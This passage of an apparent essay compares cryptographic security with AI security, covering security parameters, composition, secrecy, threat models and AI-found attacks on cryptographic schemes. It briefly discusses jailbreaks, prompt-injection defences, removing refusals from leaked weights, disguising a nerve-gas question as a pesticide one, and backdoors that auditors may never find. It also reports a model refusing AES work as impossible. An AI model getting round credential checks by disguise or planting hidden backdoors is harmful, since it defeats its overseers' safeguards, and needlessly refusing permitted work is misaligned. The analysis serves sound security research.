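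AES with a 128-bit key encrypts a message in ten rounds. Fluri and colleagues report that the best known attacks on versions with fewer rounds take about 2¹⁶ operations for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. Adding a sixth round increases the honest user's work by 20% and multiplies the attacker's by about 17 million, while adding a seventh increases the user's work by another 17% and multiplies the attacker's by about a billion billion.

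Each step up in a comparable setting for a chatbot might add a few per cent to the cost of each answer and double the number of attempts that a jailbreak needs. An attack that took 50 attempts at first would then take 55 trillion after 40 steps. Nobody knows of such a setting, and the ones that exist help much less or cost much more.

| What the owner changes | Effect on the attacker | Cost to honest users |
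|---|---|---|
| More rounds in AES | Work multiplies by millions or more per round | A little more computing |
| More weights, against copying | Queries grow roughly in proportion, in the simplest attack | Computing grows in proportion too |
| More noise in randomised smoothing | The certified distance at best grows in proportion | Lower accuracy |
| A lower ε in differential privacy | Going from 2 to 1 cuts the highest possible advantage from 0.76 to 0.46 | Lower accuracy |
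| A lower limit on queries | Half the limit doubles the time an attack takes | Half the use |

One reason for the difference is that a cipher's honest user has a key that the attacker has to find, and each extra bit of the key doubles the search. A chatbot's honest users have nothing that an attacker lacks, since both type prompts.

Attackers can also make gradual progress against a model. A key with one wrong bit decrypts a message to nonsense, just as a completely wrong key does, but a prompt that almost works often gets a partly useful answer or a slightly higher score, which the attacker can use to improve it. Cipher designers remove this kind of feedback, but a useful model has to treat similar prompts alike.

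A security parameter for models may still be possible, but without one, a developer who learns of a better attack has no setting to increase to restore security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) illustrates how such a parameter helps. An AI model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that reduced the work needed to break its smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. Doubling the key size restores the original level of security, though it makes HAWK less attractive because its main selling point was efficiency.

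### Secure parts in an insecure whole

Cryptographers often prove a large system secure by analysing its parts separately. If no efficient program can tell a real part from an ideal one, they can replace the parts with ideal versions one at a time and add up the small losses in security. If each of a thousand parts fails with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, the probability that any of them fails is at most about 2⁻⁷⁰. This method works only if the parts' security definitions cover every input that the rest of the system might send them and every way they share secrets.

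Designers often misuse a hard mathematical problem when they build on it. Naskrecki used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions, and each failure was "one level above its supporting assumption": the problem was still hard, but the construction didn't use it properly. One hash function combined pieces of text without marking where each piece ended. Under such a rule, "ab" followed by "c" gives the same result as "a" followed by "bc".

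Fluri and colleagues found similar failures. The encryption scheme SpoC repeatedly applies a sound scrambling step, but one version skips the initial scramble when there is nothing to encrypt. An attacker who requests two encryptions, one of an empty message, can work out the whole 128-bit key. Another scheme, DAGS, uses one hash function for three jobs that are separate in its security argument. Its specification doesn't require keeping them separate, so an implementation that follows it can leak what the scheme was meant to hide.

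In learning systems, the parts seldom have a suitable guarantee. A developer usually knows how often a model is right on ordinary inputs, but a model in an agent takes inputs from web pages, tools and other models, and an attacker may have influenced any of them. Villa and colleagues' composition theorem deals with this by requiring both parts to be secure against the same attacker, which is the hard thing to show.

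Failure probabilities also add up much less favourably than in cryptography. If an agent takes 50 steps and each is 99% reliable, the union bound allows the whole task to fail up to half the time. Even if the errors are independent, it fails 39% of the time.

Differential privacy is an exception because its guarantee holds against any adversary, whatever else the adversary knows. If a company trains two models on the same patients' data, one with ε = 1 and the other with ε = 2, the pair has an ε of at most 3.

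### Should developers rely on secrecy?

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and secrecy keeps away the people who would report it. NIST requires entrants in its cryptographic competitions to publish their designs in full, which is how HAWK's weakness became known before anyone had deployed HAWK.

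In tests of MELON, a defence against prompt injection, keeping its workings secret would have stopped only about a fifth of the successful attacks, so secrecy helps but is far from enough.

The case for secrecy is stronger for weights than for defences. Someone who reads a defence's design learns only how to look for flaws in it, but someone who has a model's weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Publishing a flaw also does the most good when the owner can fix it quickly. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion, which draws on Jeff Kaufman, that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security in that its flaws are hard to fix.

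They also identify two problems with openness that have not arisen in the same form in computer security. Training data largely determine how a model behaves, so publishing the complete design could mean publishing private records. And if a company reveals the measure its model optimises, people may game it. Applicants who know exactly how a hiring model scores a CV will write their CVs to score well, and the model will become worse at picking good employees without any security breach.

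In discussing misuse, Hall and colleagues compare AI to encrypted messaging, which criminals also use. Security researchers overwhelmingly supported developing encrypted messaging anyway, because the same features protect dissidents and journalists. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, since the balance of benefit and harm depends on the technology.

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still follow Kerckhoffs's principle by testing the model as though the weights had leaked. But the developer shouldn't claim that a model is robust because nobody outside the company knows how the filter works.

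### What would count as a model's key?

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to rely on the secrecy of its key alone. The key should be random and easy to replace, so a model's weights can't serve as the key. The developer's standing instructions to an agent are easier to replace, but agents often reveal details of these instructions when asked.

Some machine learning systems have real keys, but these protect something other than the model's good behaviour. A dishonest trainer can hold a signing key that activates a backdoor in the model, and an owner can keep a set of test questions secret to use as a watermark.

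A developer could also give trusted users a key. For example, a service might answer certain chemistry questions only if the user has a signed credential from a laboratory. Forging the credential would be as hard as forging any signature, so this check has a security parameter. But the service would still have to recognise which questions need the credential, and an attacker could disguise a question about nerve gas as one about pesticides.

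### Which attackers are realistic?

Appel (2025) reviewed the literature in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and reports that most research on attacks concerns evasion, in which an attacker gives a trained model inputs that it gets wrong, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. Researchers also tend to study a model alone, in settings unlike real applications, whereas companies run it as part of a larger system.

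This evidence is about what people fear, which may differ from what attackers do. Appel cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% hadn't heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, and so couldn't have worried about them. Appel also reports that attacks on machine learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. A defender would learn more from records of actual incidents, including what access the attacker had.

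*How (not) to hack AI?* makes a related complaint, that much jailbreak research uses advanced optimisation to find the worst possible prompt, although people can easily write harmful prompts by hand. The talk argues that researchers have mostly ignored attackers who use several turns of conversation, even though they are very common. It also argues that leaks of private data from a model's current conversation are a more urgent problem than repetition of its training data.

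The talk accepts that worst-case research "has its place". Cryptographers would defend it more strongly. A designer can't list everyone who will attack a system over its lifetime, and an attack that takes an expert months today may be available as a free program next year. A defence that holds against every strategy also holds against attackers the researchers didn't anticipate, such as someone who attacks through patient conversation.

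Recent events support the cryptographers on this point. Finding the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the person supervising the AI model was not an expert in lattice cryptography. A threat model that assumes attackers lack expertise can quickly go out of date. The talk is right that optimisation isn't the only danger, since human participants outdid the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' competition. But their success doesn't justify relaxing the threat model.

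Separating the attacker's strategy from its access resolves much of the disagreement. Cryptographers assume that the attacker will use its access as cleverly as possible, but they specify what that access is. Evidence about real attackers should determine whether the game gives the attacker the weights, 100 queries or one email, but it shouldn't be used to assume that the email will be clumsy. Even under worst-case assumptions, a benchmark shouldn't count harmless answers as successful attacks.

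### Is AI weakening the assumptions behind the proofs?

The proofs carried over from cryptography assume that certain problems are hard, and AI systems have become good at attacking cryptographic schemes. In *CryptanalysisBench*, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. They also broke, at full strength, 14 of 142 schemes with no known practical attack or only a very slow one.

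Only two of those 14, SpoC and KINDI, had a real flaw in the design. KINDI's designers had left out a standard check because they believed they had proved it unnecessary, but the proof was wrong. Two more had gaps in their specifications, and the other ten had bugs in the code that came with them. Most of these results reveal errors in cryptographic software, but they don't weaken the hard problems that cryptography relies on.

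Later attacks have targeted more fundamental weaknesses. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2026 that its model had broken LOCKER and ROLLO-I, two former NIST candidates, by solving their underlying decoding problem. The attack on LOCKER took two seconds and needed a 58-megabyte table, where the earlier method would have needed 42 petabytes. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts the medium-sized version of HAWK at no more than 108 bits of security, down from a target of 128.

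The quantum attack on structured lattices matters most for theory. The difficulty of structured-lattice problems depends on a size n, called the degree, and on the number of components, called the rank. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the attack's running time for a fixed rank grows roughly like n to the power log n. For n = 1,024, that expression is 2¹⁰⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴. But the real exponent includes large extra factors, so the attack is hopeless against the standards in use.

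Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards fix the degree at 256, 512 or 1,024, far too small for the attack to be worthwhile. The encryption standard, ML-KEM, reaches its higher security levels by raising the rank rather than the degree. Homomorphic encryption often uses structured lattices with degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands, so it needs its own estimate.

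The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a more dramatic result but has less practical effect. The hypothesis held, roughly, that finding values that make a logical formula true takes exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Theorems that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported, but the algorithm doesn't solve practical problems any faster, though CIRG mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation.

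Ciphers such as AES have resisted attack best. The same Anthropic project sped up the best attack of its type on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack still requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen encryptions and does not work against the full ten rounds. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on Matthew Green's cryptography blog, gives a reason to expect this resistance. Designers make such ciphers deliberately messy, whereas public-key encryption needs a neat mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut. People have found only a handful of suitable structures, and too few experts have studied them to rule out better attacks.

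AI attackers still have weaknesses. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) describes models that abandon an approach as soon as they read that it is blocked, even if the obstacle applies to only one version of it. Anthropic's model at first refused to work on AES on the grounds that progress was impossible. Checking an attack is also slow unless researchers can run it. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

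For machine learning, the effect depends on what each proof assumes. The signature backdoor needs only one-way functions, which ciphers like AES also provide if they are secure. The backdoor in random Fourier features relies on the hardness of lattice problems without the special structure, and CIRG reports that Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case that these problems are hard. This is good for encryption, but it also makes an auditor less likely to ever find such a backdoor.
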